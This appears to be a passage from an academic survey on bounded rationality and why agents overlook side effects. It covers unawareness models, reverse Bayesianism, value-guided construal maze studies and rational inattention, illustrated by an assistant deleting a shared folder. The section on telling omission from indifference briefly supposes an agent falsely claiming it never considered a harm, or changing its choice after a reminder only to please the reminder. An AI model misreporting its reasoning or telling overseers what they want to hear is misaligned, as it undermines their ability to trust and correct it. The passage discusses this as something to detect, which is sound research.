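The program that estimates first makes no mistakes, and the rule of thumb deletes two folders that the assistant should have archived. The rule of thumb still scores higher, because making the estimates lowers the score by 50 and applying the rule doesn't lower it at all. Bounded optimality permits losses like these whenever preventing them would lower the score by more than the losses do. Which program is bounded optimal also depends on what the score includes. If V measures only free disk space and time spent, the best of the four programs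 is the one that deletes without looking.

Another advantage of simple rules, Grant and Quiggin point out, is that they can take rough account of a much broader set of considerations than a formal analysis can. A formal analysis needs a probability for every combination of the propositions it includes, so in practice it can include only a few. Dennett discussed how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and Russell and Subramanian agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

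Finding the program also takes resources, but a designer or a training process does this once, and every decision the program makes benefits. This is worthwhile if the program will face conditions like those it was built for. But if the office starts keeping its only copies in private folders, the rule about folders that several people have opened will miss them, and the assistant won't learn of the change from the rule.

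### Consequences the agent has never conceived of

All these methods assume that the agent can at least conceive of the consequence. An agent is unaware of a possibility if it has never conceived of it, which is different from judging it unlikely. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning to build a house when it had never occurred to him that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted.

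Economists usually represent what an agent knows with a set of possible states, Ω. An event E is the set of states in which something is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions on unawareness:

- If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
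- She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular: K(U(E)) = ∅.
- If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

The standard framework also assumes that the agent knows anything that is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. Together with the three conditions, this implies that she is never unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

If the agent is unaware of E, then by the third condition she is also unaware of U(E), the event that she is unaware of E. The first condition, applied to U(E), then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E. But by the second condition, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state. The standard agent knows everything that is true in every state, so she must know this. This contradicts the first condition's implication, so there is no state in which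 she can be unaware of E.

Some economists hoped to avoid this sort of problem by relaxing the usual assumptions about what an agent knows about her own knowledge. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the attempt with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a dog comes. On a silent night, Holmes infers that nobody came, while Watson doesn't notice the silence and still thinks that a human, a dog or nobody might have come. Watson seems unaware of the human intruder, since he doesn't know that one came, doesn't know that he doesn't know this, and so on. But under this definition of unawareness, Watson is aware of his own unawareness of the human intruder, which is hard to make sense of.

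Dekel and colleagues also show that weaker assumptions don't help much. Suppose we require only that an agent knows the obvious truths about anything it is aware of, such as that it is true if it is true. In a standard model, an agent who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. They attribute this to using the same states for the economist's description of how the world might be and for the agent's own. Hart's states should not have included driveway regulations. They sketch a model with separate subjective states, in which a proposition the agent has never conceived of is neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a generalised state space that allows several people to be unaware of different things.

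Not everyone accepts the theorem's interpretation. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and concludes that standard models may fail for one of them but can represent the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent violates the assumption K(Ω) = Ω, so nobody can use that assumption to refute the standard model. Dekel and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, since their result with the weaker requirement doesn't use that assumption. Whoever is right about the formalism, an agent cannot calculate the value of considering a particular consequence it has never conceived of.

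### Changing beliefs when awareness grows

People do sometimes become aware of new possibilities, and they then need probabilities for them. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't supply these, because it redistributes probability only among states that the agent already had. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this case. When the agent's set of states expands, the relative likelihoods of the old events should stay the same. If p is the old probability and p′ the new one, then for any old events E and F to which the agent gave positive probability,

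p′(E) / p′(F) = p(E) / p(F)

The name comes from the direction in which probability moves. When Bayesian agents rule out a state, they divide its probability among the remaining states in proportion to the probability each already had. Here probability moves from the old states to the new ones, and each old state loses the same fraction of its probability. Suppose the assistant thinks that the folder contains either junk, with probability 0.6, or spare copies, with probability 0.4. A colleague then mentions that people sometimes keep their only copies in such folders. If the assistant gives this new possibility a probability of 0.1, junk falls to 0.54 and spare copies to 0.36, so their ratio is still 3 to 2.

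The theory covers the discovery of new acts, new consequences, and new links between acts and consequences. *Reverse Bayesianism* treats only new acts and new consequences as real expansions of the agent's world. When the agent discovers a new link, it assigns positive probability to something it had ruled out. Many side effects are probably new links. The assistant knows what it means to delete a folder and to lose a colleague's work, but it has not connected the two.

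Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and the right choice can depend on that amount. Suppose deleting scores 1 point higher than archiving on task value, and losing an only copy subtracts 50. If that is the only omitted loss, the assistant should archive whenever the probability is above 0.02. Reverse Bayesianism allows both 0.01 and 0.1, but the assistant should delete at 0.01 and archive at 0.1.

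Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake if the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. If the assistant learns that a supervisor reads a log in the folder every Friday, it should probably consider it less likely that the folder holds junk, relative to spare copies, because the folder is in use. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

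### Searching for options one doesn't know about

An agent may also be unaware of some of its own options. An assistant that doesn't know archiving exists can't choose it, however well it foresees the results of deleting. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows only some of the actions in a Markov decision process but realises that there may be others, and has an "explore" action that may reveal a new one. The function D(j, t) gives the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds, if j actions remain undiscovered and every earlier attempt has failed. This probability can rise with t, as when someone searching for the power button on a new phone has fewer places left to look. It can also fall, as when someone has spent years looking for a proof that may not exist.

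Whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all t. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to do so. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to find something new, then no algorithm can guarantee almost optimal behaviour in general. In their example, D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², and the probability that the agent has still found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). The table compares this with D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), for which the probability is 1/(t + 1).

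| Attempts without success | Probability, if D = 1/(t + 1)² | Probability, if D = 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.505 | 0.01 |

With the faster decline, the agent has a one-half chance of never finding the action, even if it searches forever and knows exactly how valuable the action would be. The agent can learn in polynomial time when the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it does in the last column, but learning can take exponential time if the sum grows much more slowly.

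Halpern and colleagues consider undiscovered states an easier problem, because an agent that tries a known action will see where it leads. This helps less with side effects, since the assistant would discover that a folder held someone's only copy only after destroying it. Their algorithm encourages such experiments by initially assuming that untried actions yield the maximum reward. Its guarantee concerns average reward over a long run, in which a single loss of 50 eventually makes no difference. The guarantee is also weak where mistakes are permanent, because policies are judged by their reward from the worst starting state. If the agent can never earn anything again from some state, the benchmark is zero and any behaviour meets it.

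### Leaving room for something else

An agent that expects surprises could add "something else happens" to its model. To use it in an expected-utility calculation, the agent needs a probability and a utility for an outcome it cannot describe. It can estimate both from experience. Suppose 3 in 100 past deletions had a bad result that nobody had thought of, and these results reduced utility by 20 on average. The assistant could subtract 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 from the value of deleting, which leaves 9.4, compared with 9 for archiving. If the average reduction were 40, the assistant would subtract 1.2, which leaves 8.8, and archiving would be better.

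A catch-all consequence, like any other, matters to the choice only if it differs between the options. The assistant therefore needs to know which option is more exposed to surprises, and it can judge this from general features of its actions without listing any consequences. For example, deleting is much harder to undo than archiving, so an unforeseen problem is likely to do more harm after a deletion.

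Economists have extended reverse Bayesianism to agents who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. In the extended theory, an agent's choices reveal a probability of discovering an unknown consequence and a utility for consequences that may not exist. An agent can therefore treat the unknown consistently, but its estimates can still be inaccurate. Past surprises may also be a poor guide to the next one, especially when the agent is doing something new.

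Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, thinks Bayesian decision theory is essentially correct for an agent that is aware of all its options and all relevant possibilities, and can judge their probability and desirability precisely. But he doubts that agents can always make such precise judgements. An agent that needs a catch-all fails the first condition and will often fail the second. For agents like this, Bradley defends a version of imprecise Bayesianism, which allows a range of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single one. Suppose the assistant can say only that the chance of a surprise that would subtract 40 from the value of deleting is between 0.01 and 0.05. Deleting is then worth somewhere between 8 and 9.6, and archiving is worth 9. The assistant's beliefs don't settle the choice, so it needs a further rule. If it cautiously compares the lowest value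 of each option, it will archive the folder.

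## Choosing a model by how well it serves planning

The value of considering applies to one consequence at a time, but what an agent gains by adding a consequence depends on what its model already contains. In the shared-drive example, an assistant that has taken account of the activity log will archive the folder anyway, so it would gain nothing by also considering the colleague's file. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating a whole simplified model at once. In their theory, value-guided construal, the best model is the one whose plan is most useful after subtracting the effort of keeping the model in mind. They proposed the theory to explain how people plan and tested it in a series of maze experiments.

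### From a construal to its value

The theory starts with a list of candidate cause-effect relationships, φ₁ to φ_N. In a living room, one of them might be that walking towards the couch ends in hitting it, and another that pulling on the coffee table moves it. Each relationship φᵢ(s′ | s, a) is a score for how well the next state s′ fits with taking action a in state s. A construal c is a subset of these relationships. Multiplying the relationships in the subset gives the transition function that the agent plans with:

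P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over all φᵢ in c

The sign ∝ means the products have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose someone playing a maze game presses an arrow key. The basic rule of movement gives a probability of 0.99999 to moving one square and 0.00001 to staying put. If there is an obstacle ahead, its relationship gives 0 to moving and 1 to staying. The products are 0 and 0.00001, which rescale to 0 and 1, so the player predicts she will stay where she is. If her construal leaves out the obstacle, she predicts she will walk through it.

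The agent then finds the plan π_c that works best under P_c. The plan's real utility, U(π_c), is its value from the starting state when the agent carries it out under the real transition function P, calculated as for any plan in a Markov decision process. For example, someone whose construal includes the coffee table but not the couch may plan to drag the table across the room along a route that makes them back into the couch.

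The value of representation is the real utility of the plan minus the cost of the construal:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Ho and colleagues set C(c) equal to the number of relationships in c. This choice generalises economic models of sparsity, in which people attend to only a few variables. AI researchers use a similar criterion when they look for "value-equivalent" models, which must get the values of plans right but may be wrong about everything else.

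The construal changes only what the agent predicts. Ho and colleagues assume that the simplified task has the same states, actions and utility function as the real one. An assistant whose construal leaves out the colleague's file still counts the destruction of her only copy as a loss of 50, but it doesn't predict that deleting the folder could destroy that copy. An indifferent assistant would instead assign the loss a utility of zero. U(π_c) is calculated with the complete utility function and the real transitions, so it includes losses that the agent did not foresee.

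### Which harm is worth modelling

In the shared-drive example, archiving was worth 9, and losing the colleague's file (5) and the log (3) reduced the value of deleting from 10 to 2. Let k be the penalty for including one of these consequences in the model. A third option is to ask the colleague whether she needs anything in the folder and then delete it. Asking takes a little time, so the task value is 9.5. The colleague can rescue her file, but the log is still lost, so the true value is 6.5.

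| Consequences in the construal | Choice between deleting and archiving | Value of representation | Choice if asking first is possible | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delete | 2 | Delete | 2 |
| Colleague's file | Archive | 9 − k | Ask, then delete | 6.5 − k |
| Log | Archive | 9 − k | Archive | 9 − k |
| Both | Archive | 9 − 2k | Archive | 9 − 2k |

With two options, it doesn't matter which harm the assistant models, and modelling both wastes effort. It should model one as long as k is below 7. With the third option, it does better to model the loss of the log, even though that is the smaller harm. It will then archive the folder, which saves both the log and the colleague's file. If it considers only the file, it will ask the colleague and then delete the folder, and the supervisor will lose the log.

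A single fact can change the ranking. If the supervisor already has a copy of the log, losing it does no harm, and asking first is worth the full 9.5. The assistant should now model the colleague's file, which gives a value of 9.5 − k. If it models only the log, it will delete the folder without asking, which gives 5 − k.

The assistant that archives because of the log never thinks about the colleague, and her file is safe only because archiving happens to protect it as well as the log. So good behaviour doesn't prove that an agent considered everyone it might have affected.

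There is a limit to how much an ideal agent loses by leaving things out. Let c* be the best construal, containing n of the N relationships. It must do at least as well as the construal that includes all of them, so

U(π_c*) − kn ≥ U(π_all) − kN

and therefore

U(π_all) − U(π_c*) ≤ k(N − n)

The loss is at most k for each relationship left out, and k is the same whoever the relationship affects. If people chose their models exactly this way, they would have no special tendency to leave out harms to others that they cared about. Such a tendency would have to come from how people search for a model, or from differences in k that the theory ignores.

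### Testing the theory with mazes

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people recruited online moved a blue dot through an 11 × 11 grid to a goal. Each maze had black walls forming a plus sign at its centre and seven blue obstacles, whose positions changed from maze to maze. The first experiment had 161 participants after exclusions and used 12 mazes, with 84 obstacles in total.

To derive predictions, the researchers treated each obstacle as one relationship that a player could include or leave out, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible construals for each maze. They computed the best plan for each construal and worked out how it would do in the real maze. Each move cost 1 and so did each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle was worth including only if it saved the player more than about one move. They then assumed that people usually, but not always, choose a construal with a high value:

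P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The smaller α is, the more reliably people choose the best construal. Ho and colleagues used 0.1. The probability that a player models an obstacle is the sum of P(c) over all the construals that contain it. For the shared drive with three options and k = α = 1, the assistant models the log with probability 0.94 and the colleague's file with probability 0.31. With two options, both probabilities are 0.58.

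After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. Ho and colleagues split the obstacles in two ways, by whether the theory gave them a probability above one half and by whether their average awareness rating was above the middle of the scale. The two splits agreed far more often than expected by chance (w = 0.52, conventionally a large effect). The theory also predicted awareness when the obstacles disappeared at the first move, so that participants had to plan the whole route beforehand.

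To test whether people simply notice whatever lies near their route, the researchers designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. For example, an obstacle might close off one side of a maze, so a player who chooses well goes round the other side and never comes near it. Rather than relying only on reports of awareness, the researchers gave 78 participants a memory test in which they had to pick which of two positions had really held an obstacle. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. This result bears on side effects because an agent that chooses well also never meets the harm from the options it rejects.

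Seeing a maze or moving through it could also have produced these memories without any planning. In one control experiment, 88 new participants looked at the same patterns for as long as the original players had, but only had to press a key when a red dot appeared. In another, 80 participants followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an original player's route. Both groups took the same memory test. The theory still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers controlled for the answers of both groups.

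Another version hid the obstacles until participants moved the mouse over them, so the mouse movements recorded what they looked at while planning. The theory again predicted which obstacles they uncovered and for how long.

Ho and colleagues compared value-guided construal with ten rival predictors. Two came from standard search algorithms, which examine promising sequences of moves without simplifying the maze. A player who planned this way would become aware of obstacles as a by-product. Two more came from theories about how people encode the places they expect to visit. The other six were simpler, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the player's route. For each of nine measures, the researchers fitted a statistical model with all eleven predictors, then removed them one at a time. Removing value-guided construal always caused the largest or second-largest loss of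 fit.

This is good evidence that people plan with selective models, and that relevance to the choice helps determine what they include. The paper's claim that people balance complexity and utility "optimally" is harder to establish, because the theory's probabilities can correlate well with awareness even if people's construals regularly fall short of the best available. The mazes also differ from the shared drive in important ways. Every obstacle was in plain view during planning, and overlooking one could only make things worse for the player.

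### How people might find a good construal

To find the best construal for one maze, Ho and colleagues made 128 plans and evaluated each against the real maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would have been far less work. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call this a paradox, because finding the exact value of a simplified model means simulating the full environment. Ho and colleagues didn't intend the calculation to describe what people do in their heads, and they left how people find good construals to future research.

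In their alternative, the planner builds the model during the simulation. A player starts by picturing a maze with only the dot, the goal and the central walls, and imagines a route to the goal. Before each imagined step, she checks that spot on the screen. If an obstacle is in the way, she adds it to her model and plans a new route from there. She also gradually forgets obstacles she hasn't needed for a while. Her construal ends up containing whatever her imagined route ran into, except what she has forgotten, and she never has to compare construals.

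Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data with this "just-in-time" model. The two theories predicted the memory test results about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for just-in-time and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The just-in-time model was clearly better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 on the initial mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 on the critical ones. In computer simulations on 40 random mazes, it also included fewer objects on average. When the researchers subtracted penalties for computation and memory use, it had the highest net score for most combinations of the two penalties. Value-guided construal scored highest only when there was no penalty for computation and a low one for memory, and planning with every object scored highest when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory.

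The just-in-time model and value-guided construal make different predictions about memory for objects that lie on the imagined path but don't affect the result. Chen and colleagues tested this with pictures of a ball above an array of bumpers. Participants predicted which of five buckets the ball would fall into, and then took a memory test on the bumpers. Some bumpers would certainly deflect the ball but not change the bucket. Others would change the bucket, but the ball had only about an even chance of hitting them. According to value-guided construal, people should remember the bumpers that would change the bucket, but they remembered the ones the ball was certain to hit. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal. However, Ho and colleagues' theory is about choosing between plans, and the participants were only predicting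 an outcome.

If people build their models in this way, side effects are easy to miss. Under value-guided construal, a planner includes the colleague's file whenever doing so would improve her choice enough. A just-in-time planner includes it only if she comes across it while imagining the deletion. She imagines opening the folder, selecting its contents and confirming, and none of these steps involves the colleague, who may not notice the loss for weeks. The just-in-time model relies on two features of the experimental tasks, that objects affect each other only when they are close together and that the whole scene stays visible. Neither is true of the lost file. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may use a similar local search in imagination and in abstract reasoning, but they tested only visible scenes, so applying the model to office work is speculative.

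### Old models and nearby objects

A planner may also keep using a model that no longer suits the task. Ho and colleagues' original paper includes a version of the theory in which people can revise their construal as they plan. The value of being in state s with construal c is then

V(s, c) = U(s) + max over c′ of [Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, c′) V(s′, c′) − |c′ − c|]

The planner chooses a new construal c′, follows its plan for one step in the real task, and receives a penalty of 1 for each relationship in c′ that was not already in c. Dropping a relationship carries no penalty. This gives the planner a mild reason to stick with the relationships it already has in mind.

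Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, propose that switching between representations takes effort of its own. They use this to explain why people can plan flexibly and yet show "functional fixedness", a failure to see how an object could serve an unusual purpose. In two preregistered online studies, participants could choose between different families of simplified representations. The researchers conclude that choosing simple, rigid ones produces this mixture of flexibility and inflexibility.

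A switching cost could make an otherwise sensible assistant delete the shared folder. Suppose it has spent the morning deleting temporary folders, using a model that contains only disk space. It now reaches the shared folder, which it can delete or archive. Adding the log to its model subtracts k = 3 from the value of switching, and changing the type of model subtracts another 5. Switching is therefore worth 9 − 3 − 5 = 1, while keeping the current model is worth 2, so the assistant deletes the folder. If it had started with the shared folder, only the 3 would apply. Including the log would then be worth 6, and the assistant would archive the folder.

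Where things are also affects whether people include them in a model. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' datasets and ran a new experiment that recorded the eye movements of 35 participants. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, even after the researchers controlled for each obstacle's relevance. Irrelevant obstacles seem to get into people's models because they are next to relevant ones, and relevant obstacles with irrelevant neighbours are more likely to be left out.

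People's awareness also matched value-guided construal better when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Some participants tended to concentrate on one half of the maze whether or not this suited the layout, and those who did so in one type of maze also did so in the other (a correlation of 0.88). In 3 of the 12 mazes with the relevant obstacles on one side, participants on average concentrated on the wrong side.

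da Silva Castanheira and colleagues modelled the effect of nearness as a spotlight. They took the probability that value-guided construal gives to each obstacle and averaged it with those of its neighbours within three squares. This version predicted awareness better than the original in all three datasets, although in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

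In the reviews that *eLife* published with the article, one reviewer objected that the study relied on people's own reports of their awareness and did not show that awareness affected how well they planned. The authors replied that, in Ho and colleagues' data, awareness of an obstacle correlated at 0.86 with how accurately other participants remembered it. They also found that participants finished faster on trials where their awareness fitted value-guided construal less well. One would expect the opposite if a construal closer to the ideal improved planning. But participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and with few wasted moves, so a poor construal could have hurt performance only a little. The authors also suggest that other influences, such as having all the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed.

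Another reviewer found it psychologically implausible that people would first form the best construal and then corrupt it by blurring it with its surroundings. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues largely agree. They think attention may act as an early filter on which construals a person considers, perhaps followed by a just-in-time process, but they leave a formal model of this to later work. If they are right, a person can miss an important consequence because nothing drew her attention to that part of the problem, however much considering it would have helped her.

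### Telling omission from indifference

So far, the evidence about what people include in their models comes mostly from their reports, their memory and what they chose to look at. An observer often has only the agent's actions. In the shared-drive example, suppose that w is the weight the assistant gives to the colleague's loss, and that m is 1 if the loss is in its model and 0 if it isn't. If nothing else is in the model, the assistant deletes the folder when

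10 − 5mw > 9

The choice depends only on the product of m and w. An assistant that cares fully about its colleague but leaves her out of its model (w = 1, m = 0) makes the same choice as one that includes her in its model but doesn't care about her (w = 0, m = 1). An observer needs to see several choices in different circumstances to tell them apart.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes how to infer from people's behaviour what they leave out of their models. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer someone's goals from her behaviour, assumes that she has an accurate and complete model of the task. An observer who assumes this and sees a driver cross a patch of ice will infer something about her preferences, when she may have left the ice out of her model.

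Their main example is a small driving game. The car earns 100 for reaching its goal, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car has a 0.4 chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something else. The driver chooses a construal C, which is now a set of objects, with probability

π(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

where H is a bias towards or against certain kinds of object. A bias of −10 against ice, for example, lowers the value of a construal by 10 for every ice patch it includes. In a scenario with two ice patches, a driver with unlimited attention avoids both. A driver with a bias of −10 crosses the first patch but not the second, and one with a bias of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

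To estimate the bias, the researchers calculate how likely the observed route would be if the driver had planned with each possible construal. They multiply each likelihood by the probability that a driver with a given bias would choose that construal, add up the products for all construals, and look for the bias that gives the highest total. They tested this method on 1,000 simulated drivers with known biases. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so high that drivers usually include parked cars in their construals whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on what they do.

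Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether preferences alone could explain the behaviour of a driver who tends to ignore ice. They fitted an inverse reinforcement learning model that allowed an extra reward for driving on ice between cones, random errors and a different discount on future rewards. The original driver crossed two such patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed only the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. At least in this scenario, changing the driver's preferences could not reproduce the effects of ignoring ice.

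This is probably because a preference against a harm applies to every route to it, while an omission affects only one. A driver who keeps well away from parked cars on a dry road evidently minds hitting them. If she then drives over ice right beside them, she is more likely to have left the ice out of her model than to be indifferent to crashing. The same reasoning applies to the assistant. If it never overwrites a colleague's file but deletes folders that contain colleagues' files, it probably cares about the files and has failed to connect them with the folder.

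The method also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate three biases. But all the drivers whose biases it estimated were simulated, and each kept the same construal throughout a trip. The researchers also assumed that they knew the driver's rewards, and left estimating rewards and biases together to future work. This assumption seriously limits the method's use for telling whether an agent left something out of its model or didn't care about it, because answering that question requires finding out what the agent cares about.

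An observer who can change the situation can run simpler tests by asking the agent, reminding it, raising the stakes or giving it more time. Asking takes the least effort. The observer can ask what the agent had in mind when it chose, as in the maze experiments, or test whether it remembers that the folder contained a colleague's work. If it doesn't remember, it is more likely to have left that fact out. Remembering is weaker evidence that the agent considered the fact, because Chen and colleagues' participants remembered bumpers that made no difference to the result. Someone who has harmed a colleague also has a motive to claim that she never thought of the colleague, a motive that participants in the maze experiments lacked.

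The other tests work best together. Suppose there is no log in the folder, so deleting is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and archiving is worth 9. The table shows four assistants that all delete the folder at first, for different reasons. For the assistant in the top row, considering the loss would subtract 5 from the value of archiving, leaving 9 − 5 = 4. That is less than deleting is worth, so the assistant doesn't consider the loss. With higher stakes, the expected loss is 12 instead of 5, and with more time, considering it subtracts 2 instead of 5.

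| Why the assistant deletes the folder | After a reminder | With higher stakes | With more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the loss takes too much effort | Archive | Archive | Archive |
| It has never conceived of the loss | Archive | Delete | Delete |
| It gives the loss a tenth of its real weight | Delete | Archive | Delete |
| It gives the loss no weight | Delete | Delete | Delete |

Each assistant has a different pattern, but no single test separates all four. A reminder separates the two omissions from the two cases where the assistant has already considered the loss. If the stakes were raised, the assistant for which thinking takes a lot of effort would behave like the one that cares only a little, but extra time would then distinguish them. An assistant that believes the loss is a tenth as likely as it is would also behave like the one in the third row, unless the reminder included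 the true probability.

Real agents will be less tidy than this. Extra time may let an agent think of something that had never occurred to it. Raising the stakes can only work if the agent has some hint of them before it considers the loss, such as a folder named "thesis". The hint also can't mention the loss itself, or it becomes a reminder.

An agent that changes its choice after a reminder may only be trying to please whoever gave it. The option of asking the colleague first provides a partial check on this. An assistant that has added only the colleague's file to its model should prefer to ask her and then delete the folder, because it values this at 9.5 and archiving at 9. An assistant that takes the reminder as a general warning to be careful is more likely to archive the folder or leave it alone.

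## Attention thresholds and many small harms

In the shared-drive example, each omitted loss was large enough to reverse the choice by itself. Harms can also be too small to matter individually but matter together, like the two kinds of asbestos dust. Suppose an assistant can schedule a meeting for 2 pm or 5 pm. The later time is better for the assistant's user by 1, but it makes ten other people get home late, at a loss of 0.2 each. The assistant would count these losses if it considered them. They total 2, more than the user's gain of 1, so it should choose 2 pm.

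If the assistant considers only one of the ten people, 5 pm still leads by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the choice stays the same. Considering that person therefore has negative value, because it takes some effort and changes nothing. The same is true of each of the others, so an assistant that assesses the harms one at a time considers none of them and chooses 5 pm, which is 1 worse than 2 pm by its own values. It would have to consider at least six people together for 2 pm to come out ahead. Two economic models of attention, rational inattention and the sparsity model, treat this case differently.

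### Paying for information

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that an agent's actions can depend on what it observes only through a channel of limited capacity, rather like a telegraph wire. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply this idea to a choice from a list of actions. Their agent can learn as much as it likes, but it pays according to how far its uncertainty falls. It chooses an information strategy F to maximise

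E[V(F(· | s))] − λ · (H(G) − E[H(F(· | s))])

G is the agent's prior belief about the payoffs of its actions. Before acting, the agent chooses what a signal s will be about and how accurate it will be, then receives it. F is the joint distribution of signals and payoffs that results from this choice, so F(· | s) is the agent's belief after receiving s. V is the expected payoff of the action that looks best given that belief. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ Pₖ log Pₖ, where Pₖ is the probability of state k. λ is the expected payoff the agent gives up to reduce entropy by one unit.

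With natural logarithms, the entropy of two equally likely states is 0.69, but it falls to 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, because less is left to find out. Matějka and McKay justify this measure by imagining an agent that asks yes-or-no questions, each of which takes effort. The expected number of questions it needs is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

They prove that if the true payoffs are v₁ to v_N, the agent chooses action i with probability

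P(i | v) = pᵢ · exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ)

where pᵢ is the overall probability of choosing action i, averaged over everything the prior allows. When information is expensive, the choice depends mostly on the pᵢ, and so on the agent's prior beliefs. When it is cheap, the agent nearly always finds the best action. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that other measures of information lead to other formulas, so the exact probabilities depend on using entropy.

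Suppose the ten people will be late only if the last direct train leaves before the meeting ends, and the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance of this. 5 pm is then worth either 1 more or 1 less than 2 pm. By symmetry, the assistant is equally likely to choose either time overall. If λ is 0.5, it chooses 5 pm 88% of the time when the ten people can catch the train and 12% when they can't. If λ is 1, these figures are 73% and 27%.

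An agent in this model can ask any question, including one about a total, and one question about the train settles all ten harms at once. The small size of each harm is therefore not the reason the assistant overlooks them.

Such an agent ignores information that is unlikely to change its choice by enough to justify the attention it takes. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller can take a train she knows well or one of two buses, each of which may be fast or slow. If the train is at least as good as a fast bus, she takes it without looking at a timetable. If she knows the two buses are the same speed, she ignores one of them.

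In the meeting example, suppose there is only a 10% chance that there is no train. The formula then implies that the assistant will choose 5 pm without checking whenever λ is above about 0.46. At λ = 0.5 it doesn't check, but it would if every payoff doubled, because doubling the payoffs has the same effect on its choices as halving λ.

An agent can leave a consequence unchecked without omitting it from its model. The assistant that doesn't check still values 5 pm at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, which includes the 10% chance of making ten people late. Rational inattention, at least in this form, assumes that the agent already has sensible beliefs about the consequences, so it explains why the agent leaves a fact unverified but not why it would leave the ten people out of its model altogether.

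### Setting small considerations to zero

Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, comes closer to omission. He points out that thousands of facts could in principle bear on a decision, including interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazon rainforest. His agent starts from a default picture of the world and gives each consideration i a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1. If a variable really differs from its default by xᵢ, the agent acts as if it differed by mᵢxᵢ. It chooses the weights to minimise

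½ Σᵢⱼ (1 − mᵢ) · Λᵢⱼ · (1 − mⱼ) + κ Σᵢ mᵢ

and then takes the action that would be best if the simplified picture were true. The sum on the left approximates the utility that the agent loses by acting on this picture, and the sum on the right is the cost of attention, with κ as its price. Each Λᵢⱼ measures how much it matters to neglect considerations i and j together:

Λᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ · aᵢ · aⱼ · |u″|

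Here σᵢⱼ is the average of the product xᵢxⱼ, and aᵢ is how far a one-unit change in xᵢ should move the action. |u″| is how sharply utility falls as the action moves away from the best one.

If the agent regards the considerations as uncorrelated, every Λᵢⱼ with i ≠ j is zero, and the solution is

mᵢ = max(0, 1 − κ/Λᵢᵢ)

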